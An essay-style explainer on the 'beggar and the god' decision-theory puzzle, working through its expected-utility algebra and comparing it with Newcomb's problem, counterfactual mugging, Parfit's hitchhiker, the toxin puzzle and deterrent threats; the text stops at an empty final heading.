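# The Beggar and the God: Should You Follow a Plan That Pays Only in Branches You Are Not In?

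## The story, where it came from, and the ideas it needs

The beggar and the god is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain. It concerns a traveller who will do well on average only if willing to pay a small price when paying brings nothing back. Josh von Korff, then a physics student at Berkeley, described the story in conversation, and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported it in 2007. The puzzle is whether a traveller who has just met the beggar, and so knows that no reward is coming, should pay anyway.

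### The story and its stipulations

The story is set in ancient Greece, where a traveller meets either a beggar or a god on the road each day. The traveller can give a beggar a penny or keep it. With a god, the traveller has no decision to make, and the god gives them a gold coin if and only if they would have given a penny to a beggar met in the god's place.

The condition works in both directions. People who would have given receive the coin without parting with a penny that day, and people who would have refused receive nothing, whatever they promise once they see who is standing in front of them. The four possible results are these:

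| | Meets a beggar | Meets a god |
|---|---|---|
| Would give a beggar a penny | Loses a penny | Gains a gold coin |
| Would refuse a beggar | Keeps the penny | Gains nothing |

Easwaran stated two of the story's assumptions outright. The first is that the traveller acts only from self-interest, so the beggar's hunger doesn't matter to the traveller. A kind person would have a reason to give to the poor whatever the gods did, and would face no puzzle. The second is that chance decides whether a beggar or a god appears, and that gods are neither so rare that a sensible person would ignore them nor so common that beggars hardly matter.

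He took the rest for granted, but the puzzle depends on it just as much. The god must be reliable, which is demanding, because the god has to know how this traveller would have behaved in a meeting that never took place. The story leaves open how the god finds out. Perhaps the god can read character or work through the traveller's reasoning. Decision theorists call such a god a predictor, meaning a being who works out what someone would do in a situation and acts on the answer. The traveller's generosity must also have no influence on who turns up. If generous people met more gods, giving pennies would be a way of attracting gods, and the decision would be an ordinary investment.

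Finally, the traveller knows all of this and can tell a beggar from a god. The second point matters because gods in Greek myth often go about in disguise. A traveller who gave in case the beggar was a god would be making a different and much easier choice.

### Where the story came from

Easwaran's report grew out of conversations with von Korff about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor fills a box or leaves it empty depending on what it expects the chooser to do. Von Korff had worked out a decision protocol (a general procedure for making decisions) in which a person settles all their future choices now and then sticks to them. The story of the beggar and the god illustrates a consequence of this protocol, which is that someone who follows it gives the beggar the penny.

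Easwaran thought this a very odd way to behave. As he described it, the traveller gives up a penny in the actual world so that a counterpart, the version of the traveller who would have existed if a god had come that day, can have a gold coin. But he also granted that giving seems to be the best overall plan for someone who does not yet know who will come. Both reactions are reasonable, and the puzzle is difficult because it is hard to accept both at once.

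Readers now know the text through a long quotation in a comment on an online forum. The comment is beneath Vladimir Nesov's post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), which poses a similar puzzle with a coin toss in place of the road and dollars in place of pennies and gold. The commenter quoted Easwaran's report and remarked that von Korff "also reinvents counterfactual mugging", but the report is two years older than the post. Nesov did not mention the beggar and the god, and the two puzzles look like independent discoveries.

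Von Korff's traveller is on the road every day, whereas Nesov stipulated that his chooser would never meet the predictor again. The difference matters because, as a reader pointed out beneath the quotation, paying is much less counterintuitive when the game repeats. A traveller who expects to be out tomorrow might give today out of prudence, to keep up a habit that a god will later reward. The hard case is a single day considered without regard to later ones.

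### Branches, policies and expected utility

A branch is one of the ways a chance event can turn out, together with everything that follows from it. The traveller's day has two branches, one with a beggar and one with a god. Calling them branches does not imply that both happen somewhere. If the traveller is looking at a beggar, the branch with the god is only something that might have happened.

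At dawn, the traveller knows the odds but has met nobody. A judgement made then is ex ante. Suppose that by noon the traveller has met someone, who turned out to be a beggar. A judgement made with that knowledge is ex post. Only the traveller's knowledge of the day has changed since dawn. The traveller's tastes and the god's rules for handing out gold are the same.

It also helps to separate an act from a policy. Handing over this penny to this beggar is an act. A policy is a complete rule that states what to do in each situation that might arise, and "plan" is the everyday word for it. Since the traveller has no choice to make in front of a god, a policy for the day only has to cover the beggar, which leaves two candidates. The giving policy is "give the penny if you meet a beggar", and the refusing policy is "keep the penny if you meet a beggar". (A traveller might also resolve to toss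 a coin over it. The story does not settle how the god would treat such a person, and nothing of interest turns on the answer.)

The distinction matters because the act of giving affects only one branch, while the policy of giving affects both. The act leaves the beggar a penny richer and the traveller a penny poorer. A traveller who holds the policy may instead meet a god and never hand over a penny, but the god still responds to what that traveller would have done with a beggar.

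Comparing policies ex ante requires weighing a small loss in one branch against a large gain in the other. The standard tool is expected utility, where utility measures how much a person values an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines an act's expected utility as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability. The same average can rank policies. For the traveller, it is simplest to measure utility in pennies and assume that each penny is worth as much as the last.

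According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the average can be used in its simplest form only if the states one averages over are independent of the options. The encyclopedia entry illustrates what goes wrong otherwise with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. He has forgotten that studying changes his chance of passing. The traveller is right to treat the odds of a god as fixed, because chance alone decides who comes down the road.

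Suppose, then, that a god appears on half of all days and that a gold coin is worth 100 pennies. The story fixes neither figure, and these are only for illustration. The giving policy has an expected utility of

0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 100 = 49.5 pennies,

while the refusing policy has an expected utility of zero, since a traveller who would refuse neither gains nor loses in either branch. Ex ante, giving is far better. Once the beggar is there, however, the second half of the sum no longer describes anything that could happen today, and what remains is the loss of a penny.

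### Newcomb's problem and two theories of choice

Philosophers had been arguing about predictors for decades before von Korff's story of the traveller. Their main example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. A chooser faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and must take either the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the chooser to one-box, or left it empty if it expected the chooser to two-box. The chooser knows all this.

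Evidential decision theory is the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected value, given that one performs it. In course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the predictor is right 99% of the time. A person who one-boxes can therefore expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. A person who two-boxes will very probably find the opaque box empty, and can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. So an evidential decision theorist takes one box.

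Causal decision theory is the rule of choosing the act whose effects have the highest expected utility. The predictor has already either filled the box or left it empty, and nothing the chooser does now can change that. So a causal decision theorist uses the same probability that the box is full when evaluating both acts. Joe Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* gives an example in which that probability is 1%, making one-boxing worth $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000. A different probability would change both totals, but two-boxing would still be worth $1,000 more.

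The two theories disagree about whether an act is better for causing a good result or for being evidence of one. An evidential decision theorist prefers one-boxing because it is a sign that the million is there. A causal decision theorist objects that producing a sign of money does not get you money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry agrees, and holds that when the act that would be good news and the act that would do some good are different, one should do the second.

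Von Korff fully agreed with neither camp. He thought one should take one box, but also that one should smoke in the smoking lesion case, where a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and smoking itself does no harm. A causal decision theorist smokes, because abstaining would not remove the lesion. On the usual account, an evidential decision theorist abstains, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion, though some defenders of the evidential theory dispute this. Anyone who wants both to one-box and to smoke needs a further principle, which von Korff tried to supply with his protocol.

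The beggar and the god resembles Newcomb's problem in that a predictor rewards people for what they would do. But Newcomb's chooser doesn't know what is in the opaque box, so one-boxing can be good news about its contents. The traveller at noon already knows that today's encounter is with a beggar, so giving the penny can neither cause a gold coin today nor be evidence of one. Someone who applies either causal or evidential decision theory to the act itself, on a single day and given what the traveller now knows, will keep the penny. One-boxers and two-boxers can therefore agree about this act while still disagreeing about Newcomb's problem.

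The older debate's question of whether to evaluate the preparation or the act also arises here. According to the encyclopedia entry, a causal decision theorist can accept that a rational person who expects to face Newcomb's problem should cultivate a disposition to one-box, and still hold that one-boxing is irrational when the time comes. Similarly, on the road, it would be rational at dawn to make oneself into a giver, if one could, but it might still be irrational to give at noon.

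Ten years after his report, in a public question-and-answer session titled *I'm Kenny Easwaran, philosopher working on formal epistemology, decision theory*, Easwaran (2017) described the dispute as one about when to judge rationality. Causal decision theorists, he suggested, judge it at the latest possible moment, when a person is taking or leaving the second box. Defenders of functional decision theory, a newer rival, judge it at the earliest, as if each of us had once chosen what kind of reasoner to be. He considered both assessments legitimate, along with assessments of the stages in between, such as planning or the years of education. He also accepted that in problems of this type, the habits that best serve a person's ends lead to acts that serve them badly, and he called this a tragedy of rationality.

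That may describe the traveller's position accurately, but it gives the traveller little help in deciding whether to hand over the penny or walk on. If the judgement on the habit conflicts with the judgement on the act, the traveller needs to know which takes priority. Is the right act the one that the best policy prescribes, or the one that is best given what the traveller now knows?

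## Why the best plan in advance asks for a losing act on the road

The clash between the plan and the act does not depend on the figures chosen for the odds and the coin, and some algebra shows its source. Suppose the traveller meets a god with probability p and a beggar with probability 1 − p. Giving a beggar the penny costs the traveller c, and the gold coin is worth R. For now, assume that the god never misjudges anyone and that no rival god rewards people for refusing.

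### The plan at dawn and the act at noon

A traveller with the giving policy gains R if a god comes and loses c if a beggar comes. Ex ante, the policy is worth

pR − (1 − p)c,

while the refusing policy is worth 0. Giving is therefore the better plan when pR is greater than (1 − p)c. Moving the terms in p to one side turns this into

p > c/(R + c).

Suppose c is 1 penny, the coin is worth 1,000 pennies and a god appears on half of all days. The giving policy then gains 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 1 = 499.5 pennies a day on average. The break-even point is p = 1/1,001. At that rate the traveller meets one god in 1,001 days on average and gives 1,000 pennies to beggars on the other days, which equals the value of the one gold coin. Easwaran wanted gods to be reasonably common, but the policy gains on average even when they are much rarer. The same formula gives $4,950 in *Counterfactual Mugging*, where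 the price is $100, the prize is $10,000 and a fair coin decides between them.

This sum counts the god's gold as a gain from the giving policy. A causal decision theorist can accept that only if adopting the policy helps cause the payment. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, point out that which policy is best in advance, by causal standards, depends on when one judges it and on how the predictor works. In their example, Newcomb's predictor reads the chooser's DNA at birth, so nothing the chooser resolves later can put money in the box. If the god also relies on something fixed before dawn, resolving at dawn to give has no effect on the god and only adds an expected cost of (1 − p)c. Both kinds of theorist will agree that giving is the best plan if the god responds to the resolution itself, after the traveller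 has made it. The rest of this analysis assumes such a god.

By noon, a beggar is standing on the road. The probability of a beggar is now 1, so giving is worth −c and refusing is worth 0. Neither p nor R appears in this comparison. If the coin were worth a million pennies, the giving policy would be worth far more at dawn, but the act of giving at noon would still be worth −c.

Causal and evidential decision theorists reach these noon figures by different calculations, which MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, set out in a common notation. An evidential decision theorist computes

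E[U | act, observation],

the expected utility given that one performs the act and has seen what one has seen. A causal decision theorist computes

E[U | do(act), observation],

where "do" means treating the act as if someone had set it from outside, so that it carries no information about its own causes. Both formulas include the observation. If the observation is a beggar, both come to −c for giving and 0 for keeping the penny.

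*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that the two calculations diverge in Newcomb's problem because only the evidential theorist lets the act change the probability of a hidden state. Once the chooser can see the state, the act can no longer change its probability. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a version in which both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has put the million in the second box only if it expected the chooser to take that box alone after seeing the million there. Under either theory, someone who can see the million takes both boxes.

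Giving to a beggar might suggest that a god would have paid the traveller had they met, but the traveller does not have that money to spend.

### Why planning ahead and choosing step by step usually agree

If a more generous god gave a gold coin to everyone, the giving policy would be worth pR − (1 − p)c and the refusing policy would be worth pR. Refusing would then be better both at dawn, by (1 − p)c, and at noon, by c.

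Normally, a person can plan for each branch separately and still agree with the plan once one of the branches has become actual. Suppose a god comes with probability p, and a policy pays G if a god comes and B if a beggar comes. The policy is then worth pG + (1 − p)B. If G is the same for both policies, it cancels when we subtract one policy's value from the other's, leaving the difference in B multiplied by 1 − p. The noon comparison uses the same difference without that factor, so the same policy comes out ahead in both.

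In von Korff's story, G is R for a giver and 0 for a refuser, because the god's payment depends on what the traveller would do in the other branch. The dawn comparison therefore contains a term, pR, that the noon comparison lacks, and without it there would be no puzzle.

In economics, dynamic consistency requires that the best plan for a contingency still be best when the contingency arises. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, explain that people who maximise expected utility meet this requirement if they use Bayes' rule to revise their probabilities in light of new information. But Hanany and Klibanoff compare a plan only with alternatives that have the same consequences if the contingency does not arise. To show why, they describe someone dividing a fixed budget among bets on several events. Once one event has happened, betting everything on it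 would have been better, but nobody thinks this makes the original division inconsistent.

The giving and refusing policies have different consequences if a god comes, so the requirement does not cover them, and a traveller who plans to give but then keeps the penny has not violated it. The comparison with the bettor is limited, however, because the bettor has already placed the money when the results come in, while the traveller still has the penny and can decide what to do with it.

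Plans can also conflict with later choices when the payoffs are ordinary. Hanany and Klibanoff adapt an example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, in which an urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on black than on red if yellow pays nothing, but would rather bet on red if yellow also pays, because they prefer bets whose odds they know. If they learn that the ball is not yellow before they choose a colour, the remaining choice is the same in both cases, so anyone who considers only what is left must reverse one of their plans. This conflict comes from an attitude to unknown odds, since the payment on yellow does not depend on the colour chosen. The traveller's conflict comes from the payoffs, because the traveller knows the odds and has an ordinary attitude to them.

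Considering each branch separately seems to support a plan, made at dawn, to keep the penny. If a beggar comes, the traveller does better by keeping it, and if a god comes, there is nothing to decide. This resembles the sure-thing principle, which L. J. Savage illustrated with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Democrats would win an election, and would also buy it if he knew the Republicans would win. The businessman concludes that he should buy it even though he doesn't know who will win. In *The Sure-Thing Principle*, Pearl (2016) shows that this reasoning is safe only if the act does not change the probabilities of the events. The student who saw no point in studying overlooked this condition.

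The road satisfies Pearl's condition, because being generous does not make the traveller more likely to meet a god. The argument still fails, because the sure-thing principle applies only when both branches favour the same policy, and here they favour opposite ones. The traveller has nothing to decide in front of a god, but the giving policy is worth R more there than the refusing policy.

*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a blog post about Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, sets out conditions under which one might expect a plan to be rational to choose if and only if each of its steps is rational to carry out: the person's basic desires stay the same, they update their beliefs in the standard way, and they expect to choose rationally throughout. The traveller can meet all of these conditions.

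The post's main example is a case of Ahmed's in which they also seem to hold. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, the person must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. A causal decision theorist who takes the choices in turn may one-box and then bet that the prediction was right, expecting $125. But with the same $100 in the box, taking both boxes and betting that the prediction was wrong would have paid $175. According to the post, the mismatch arises because evaluating whole plans presupposes control over both choices at once, while the person only ever controls the current one. An evidential decision theorist avoids the mismatch in this case, because one-boxing and betting that the prediction was right looks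 best both as a plan and step by step, but neither theorist avoids it on the road.

The usual methods for finding a best plan also assume that the best plan and the best act agree. They work backwards, settling the last choice first and using it to evaluate earlier ones. Everitt and colleagues build time-consistent plans this way, and think that someone who abandons a plan has failed to anticipate their own actions. A traveller who plans backwards will foresee keeping the penny and so expect nothing from the god. The plan and the act then agree again, but the traveller forgoes the 499.5 pennies a day. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) note in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that the Bellman equation, the standard formula for planning backwards, does not hold when rewards depend on the policy as well as on the act.

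Agreement can also be restored in the other direction, by continuing to count the branch that did not happen. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses an update rule of this kind for learning programs whose surroundings may respond to their policy. When an observation rules out a branch, the rule carries forward that branch's value. Applied to the traveller, this would leave giving ahead at noon, as it was at dawn. The amount carried forward would have to be pR for giving and 0 for refusing, because a single amount added to both would cancel. Such a rule keeps the traveller's preferences stable, but only by counting gold that the traveller knows is not coming, which is what someone who refuses objects to.

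### A god who makes mistakes

The god does not need to be infallible. Suppose the god judges each traveller correctly with probability q. When a god comes, a giver receives the coin with probability q, and a refuser receives it by mistake with probability 1 − q. The giving policy is now worth pqR − (1 − p)c and the refusing policy is worth p(1 − q)R. Subtracting the second from the first, giving is the better plan when

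p(2q − 1)R > (1 − p)c.

With stakes of a penny against 1,000 pennies and even odds of a god, this becomes 500(2q − 1) > 0.5, so q need only exceed 0.5005. If the god is right three times in four, the policy of giving is worth 374.5 pennies a day, and the policy of refusing is worth 125.

Newcomb's problem has the same threshold for anyone who compares policies in advance, because $1,000 is also a thousandth of $1,000,000. Cooper and colleagues calculate that with a 75% accurate predictor, one-boxing is worth $750,000 on average and two-boxing $251,000. Everitt and colleagues observe more generally that the predictor can be little better than random if the stakes are high enough. Their everyday examples include employers who predict whether an employee will be trustworthy and parents who predict what their children intend.

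Greater accuracy is needed when gods are rarer. With the same penny and coin, the figures are as follows:

| Chance of a god | Accuracy at which giving breaks even |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.5005 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.5045 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5495 |
| 1 in 500 | 0.7495 |
| 1 in 1,001 | 1 |

The formula assumes that the god is equally good at recognising givers and refusers. If not, the difference between a giver's chance of being paid and a refuser's should replace 2q − 1. A high success rate does not prove that these chances differ. In a country where everyone gives to beggars, a god who paid every traveller without looking would have a perfect record, but would also pay a refuser who arrived there.

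None of this affects the comparison at noon. A traveller who gives to a beggar is c worse off, however often the god makes mistakes.

### Giving some of the time

A traveller might also adopt a policy of giving with some probability x, perhaps by rolling dice in front of the beggar. If the god responds in proportion, and hands over the coin with probability x, the policy is worth

x[pR − (1 − p)c].

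This rises steadily with x whenever the bracket is positive, so if giving is worthwhile at all, it is best to give every time. Bell and colleagues formalise Newcomb's problem similarly. Their predictor fills the opaque box with probability x, the chooser's chance of one-boxing. The opaque box holds 10 units or nothing, and the transparent box holds 5. For any given policy, two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing, but the policy's average payoff is 5 + 5x, so the best policy is to one-box every time.

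"The Beggar and the God" contrasts this with Death in Damascus, a problem in which Death goes to whichever of two cities he expects a person to be in. The best policy there is to choose a city at random, because being predictable is dangerous. The traveller has no reason to be unpredictable.

If the god's response were not proportional to how often the traveller gives, the best plan could be to give only some of the time. For example, if the god paid everyone who gave at least half the time, a traveller who tossed a fair coin would average 499.75 pennies a day instead of 499.5. Cooper and colleagues use the term "dependence function" for the rule that links one's own probability of acting, x, to the response of a predictor or a twin. In one of their examples, the twin remains somewhat indecisive however firm one is oneself, and the function is 1/6 + 2x² − (4/3)x³, which flattens out as x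 approaches 1. If the god paid with that probability, the best plan would be to give about 99.975% of the time. With stakes this unequal, holding back is worthwhile only where giving slightly less often barely changes the god's response.

### What "every day" could mean

These calculations all cover a single day, but von Korff's traveller is on the road every day. How much that matters depends on how the days are connected.

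If there is only one journey, as in *Counterfactual Mugging*, nothing does, and no later day can make up for the lost penny.

Suppose instead that the journeys repeat independently. Chance decides each morning who will come, and each god considers only what the traveller would have done that day. This is closest to the story's wording, where the god asks about a beggar who might have been there instead. The giving policy now looks even better in advance, because the gains are more dependable. With even odds, a giver has one chance in two of coming out ahead on a single day, but 1,023 chances in 1,024 after ten days, since a single coin more than covers nine pennies. But giving to today's beggar does not affect any later god, so the causal value of the act is still −c.

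The traveller would not learn to give by trial and error either. Bell and colleagues examine learning programs that estimate the value of each act from experience and increasingly choose the one that scores best. They prove that if such a program keeps trying all the options and settles on a policy, that policy's acts must be the best ones given that policy. Giving fails this test because, whatever policy the gods are responding to, keeping the penny scores one penny better with every beggar.

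An evidential decision theorist may have a reason to give even when the days are independent. Giving today could be evidence that one will be a giver tomorrow, and so good news about tomorrow's gold. With the figures above and one more day to come, this good news outweighs the penny if the probability of being a giver tomorrow is at least about 0.002 higher for a traveller who gives today than for one who refuses. But travellers who already know their own characters learn nothing about tomorrow from today's act, so they don't have this reason to give.

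Everything changes if the gods judge travellers by their past conduct. Suppose a god pays anyone who gave to the last beggar they met. Giving today then secures a coin from every god who comes before the next beggar, and the expected number of such gods is p/(1 − p). So the act is worth

pR/(1 − p) − c,

which is positive under exactly the same condition as before, p > c/(R + c). With even odds, it comes to 999 pennies for each beggar, or 499.5 a day, since beggars come on half the days. The sums match those for the original plan, but here the penny causes the later payments, and a causal decision theorist will give it willingly. The same is true if the gods respond only to the traveller's present character but each gift strengthens a habit of giving.

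Readers of *Counterfactual Mugging* drew a similar distinction in the comments. One described a neighbour, Bob, who buys you one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 lottery while you are out. The ticket loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Another reader replied that repaying Bob is an investment in a long relationship, which the original puzzle does not offer. The traveller's penny is the same kind of investment if the gods remember it and the traveller has more journeys to make.

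## Other puzzles with the same structure, and where they differ

### Counterfactual mugging

The puzzle closest to von Korff's is in Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*. A being called Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega is asking you for $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you are someone who would pay after tails. Omega is completely honest and can work out what you would have done in a situation that never arose. You will not meet it again, and nothing else depends on your answer.

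Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, by the same formula as the giving policy. It would still have an expected gain of $1 if the coin had only a 1 in 100 chance of landing heads. After the coin lands tails, paying loses $100 and gains nothing.

Tails corresponds to the beggar and heads to the god, the $100 to the penny, and the $10,000 to the gold coin. Omega is the predictor. Gary Drescher described a similar scenario in *Good and Real*, where the chooser has to deduce how the coin fell. He and Nesov both noted that paying is easier to defend if the coin is quantum and every outcome happens somewhere, since someone then receives the money. Nesov ruled out this defence by stipulating a coin that lands the same way in almost every world.

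The two puzzles differ in who asks for the money. In one, a beggar asks, and the traveller can see that he is a beggar with no part in the god's arrangements. In the other, Omega asks for the $100 and would also have paid the prize, and you have to trust it about how the coin landed. Nesov stipulates that Omega is telling the truth, but many people will still suspect a swindle, and someone who refuses for that reason has not answered his question.

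A less obvious difference is that Nesov's chooser hears of the game only after the coin has landed. Nesov points out that with some warning, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you failed to pay, and you would then have lost less by paying. The traveller knows the rules at dawn and has time to adopt a plan, but Nesov's chooser never had a chance to adopt the policy whose value is $4,950. This makes paying harder to defend, at least to a causal decision theorist, because a policy adopted after the toss cannot help cause the prize to be awarded.

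### A card game that needs no god

Scott Garrabrant devised a card game with the same structure. According to the guide to counterfactual mugging on the forum LessWrong, he prefers it because Nesov's puzzle feels like a trick, whereas in the card game the player creates the difficulty by trying to keep a secret.

Two players, A and B, play a game once. A draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to B. B then states a probability, b, that the card is high. A loses b² dollars whatever the card is. B loses b² dollars if the card is low and (1 − b)² dollars if it is high. B has a reason to be truthful, because if B believes that the card is high with probability r, B's expected loss is r(1 − b)² + (1 − r)b², which is smallest when b = r. B is very good at working out how A thinks, but sits in another room and cannot read A's face.

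Suppose A draws a low card. If A shows it, B states a probability of 0 and A loses nothing. If A hides it, A loses money unless B is certain the card is low. Considering only the card in hand, A should show it.

But if A is the kind of player who shows low cards, B will conclude that a hidden card is high and state a probability of 1. If A never shows a card, B learns nothing and states 1/2. The losses are as follows:

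| Policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a low card, hide a high one | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Never show a card | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

Showing low cards only some of the time does not help. If A shows them with probability s and B knows this, the average loss is 1/(2(2 − s)) dollars, which is 33 cents when s is one half. B's stated probability averages 1/2 under any policy that B understands. Because A's loss depends on the square of that probability, A does best to keep it at 1/2 every time.

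A player who hides a low card gives up 25 cents, and the same policy saves the counterpart with the high card 75 cents. If we substitute these amounts for the penny and the gold coin, with even odds, the formula for the giving policy yields 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25, which is the difference between the two averages in the table.

B must know how this particular player behaves, but can learn that without any supernatural power. If B assumed that nobody ever shows a card, A could show low cards and lose nothing on them, while losing only 25 cents on high ones, for an average loss of 12.5 cents. The game has ordinary parallels when other people know our habits. For example, someone who says "no comment" only when there is something to hide gives the secret away, so anyone who wants to be able to keep secrets must sometimes refuse to answer even when the honest answer would clear them.

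### Payers who have already gained

In some well-known puzzles, the person asked to pay has already had the benefit. One is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after Derek Parfit, who discussed such a case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A self-interested person is stranded in the desert, and a driver offers a lift if the person will pay on reaching town. The driver is good at reading faces and will leave behind anyone who does not really mean to pay.

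Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* sets the payment at $1,000, and *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) puts the harm of being left in the desert at $1,000,000. Once in town, the hitchhiker gains nothing by paying. A causal decision theorist can foresee that they will reason this way, so they cannot honestly promise to pay the driver, and they die in the desert.

At the moment of payment, the hitchhiker and the traveller look alike, since each can hand over money for nothing in return. But if the driver is reliable, only hitchhikers who will pay ever reach town, and one who pays is $999,000 better off than if they had been disposed to refuse. The traveller in front of a beggar would have met the same beggar even if disposed to refuse, so being a giver leaves them a penny worse off.

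Like the god, the driver need not predict perfectly. If the driver is right three times in four, a hitchhiker who would pay has an expected loss of $250,750, compared with $750,000 for one who would refuse.

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case that involves no chance. A billionaire will give you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks your intention at midnight, and if you pass, the money is in your account by ten the next morning. You are then free not to drink the toxin. The contract rules out hypnosis, bets with other people and anything else that would give you a separate reason to drink.

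Kavka thought it would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to earn the money. He argued that reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as evidence limits what we can believe, and you know that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink. The traveller may face the same obstacle at dawn, trying to form an intention to give while knowing that giving will bring no gain at noon. But the scanner detects only what someone intends, whereas the god responds to what they would do. Someone who sincerely intended to give, but would have changed their mind in front of the beggar, would pass the billionaire's test and fail the god's.

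David Gauthier rejected Kavka's view that there is no reason to drink the toxin. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he argued that it is rational to carry out a commitment if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never made one. A person who drinks the toxin has a million dollars and a day's illness, which most people would prefer to neither, so on his view drinking is rational. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, replies that Gauthier has not shown that an act inherits its rationality from the intention behind it.

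Even if Gauthier is right about the toxin, his test does not support giving when applied to a single day, because a giver who meets a beggar ends the day a penny poorer than someone who never made a plan.

Gauthier saw that chance could cause this trouble. In one of his examples, two farmers can help each other with the harvest. Working alone is worth 5 to the first farmer. Helping each other is worth 8 to him with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, an expected value of 6.4, so it seems sensible for him to assure his neighbour that he will return any help. But if he is unlucky, keeping his word leaves him with 0 instead of the 5 he would have had working alone, and by Gauthier's test he should not keep it.

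The farmer also cannot offer to help only if he is lucky. His neighbour gets 9 from working alone, 10 from mutual help and 0 from helping without return. An offer he would keep only four times in five gives her an expected 8, so she will decline it. He loses a favourable arrangement because he would not honour it in the branch where it turns out badly.

This case is much closer to the traveller's than the toxin puzzle is, because chance alone determines whether you end up in the branch where keeping to the plan is a mistake by Gauthier's test. But the unlucky farmer has had his neighbour's help with the harvest, while the traveller who meets a beggar has received nothing from the god.

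### Threats that nobody should have to carry out

A deterrent threat also commits someone to an act they would rather not perform, but its purpose is to make that act unnecessary. David Lewis set out the difficulty in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). The best way to prevent an attack may be to form a genuine intention to retaliate, even though retaliating would only do further harm. Lewis concluded that it can be right to form the intention and wrong to carry it out, and he saw no contradiction because these are different acts. A defender of refusing the beggar can likewise say that it is right to resolve at dawn to give and wrong to hand over the penny at noon.

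In Gauthier's example, two neighbours share the upkeep of a lane. One plans to stop contributing, expecting the other to maintain it alone. The second threatens to let the lane fall into ruin, which would be worse for both. If the threat works, the lane stays in repair and the second neighbour doesn't have to carry out the threat.

Some simple algebra shows how this differs from giving to beggars. Suppose that a provocation costs its victim H, and that retaliating costs the victim a further K. Other people provoke a known retaliator with probability r and a known non-retaliator with probability n. The policy of retaliating is then better when

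(n − r)H > rK.

If H and K are both 100, and a reputation for retaliating cuts the chance of provocation from 1 in 2 to 1 in 100, the retaliator loses 2 on average and the non-retaliator loses 50. The policy is valuable because it makes provocation rare. On the road, by contrast, givers and refusers are equally likely to meet a beggar. The whole advantage of giving has to come from the days when a god comes, and the traveller still pays whenever a beggar comes, however good the policy is.

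If the predictor is perfect, the branch in which a threat or a refusal hurts the person making it may never occur. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a blackmailer who can predict how victims will respond and sends no letter to anyone with a firm policy of refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that someone who does receive a letter should, when considering refusal, imagine a world in which it never came. The traveller cannot reason this way about the penny, because no policy would have kept the beggar off the road.

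If the neighbour stops maintaining the lane despite the threat, the threat has failed, and Gauthier took such a failure as evidence that making the threat had been a mistake. A beggar's arrival, however, is no evidence that the traveller misjudged the odds at dawn. Both commitments still fail Gauthier's test, because carrying out either leaves the person worse off than if they had made no commitment.

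Gauthier once defended carrying out failed threats. MacIntosh (2022) describes Gauthier's 1984 theory as endorsing both threats and assurances, and his 1994 theory as endorsing only assurances. The later theory is slightly more permissive than that, because Gauthier allowed that a threat might belong to a general policy, in which case the person should ask whether they are better off overall than if they had never adopted the policy. By this test, a traveller who is on the road every day can count gold from other days and may be right to give, but Nesov's chooser has no other days to count.

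Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, objected to counting past benefits this way. He imagined being on a desert island with someone who makes threats, and training himself to ignore them. This disposition once saved his life. Now his companion threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. On Gauthier's view, as Parfit read it, he should keep the coconut and die, because the disposition has done him more good than harm overall. Parfit thought this absurd, since a benefit he has already received gives him no reason to die now. The objection applies equally to a traveller with a purse full of gold from earlier days, who will keep it whether or not today's beggar gets a penny.

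### Whom the policy helps

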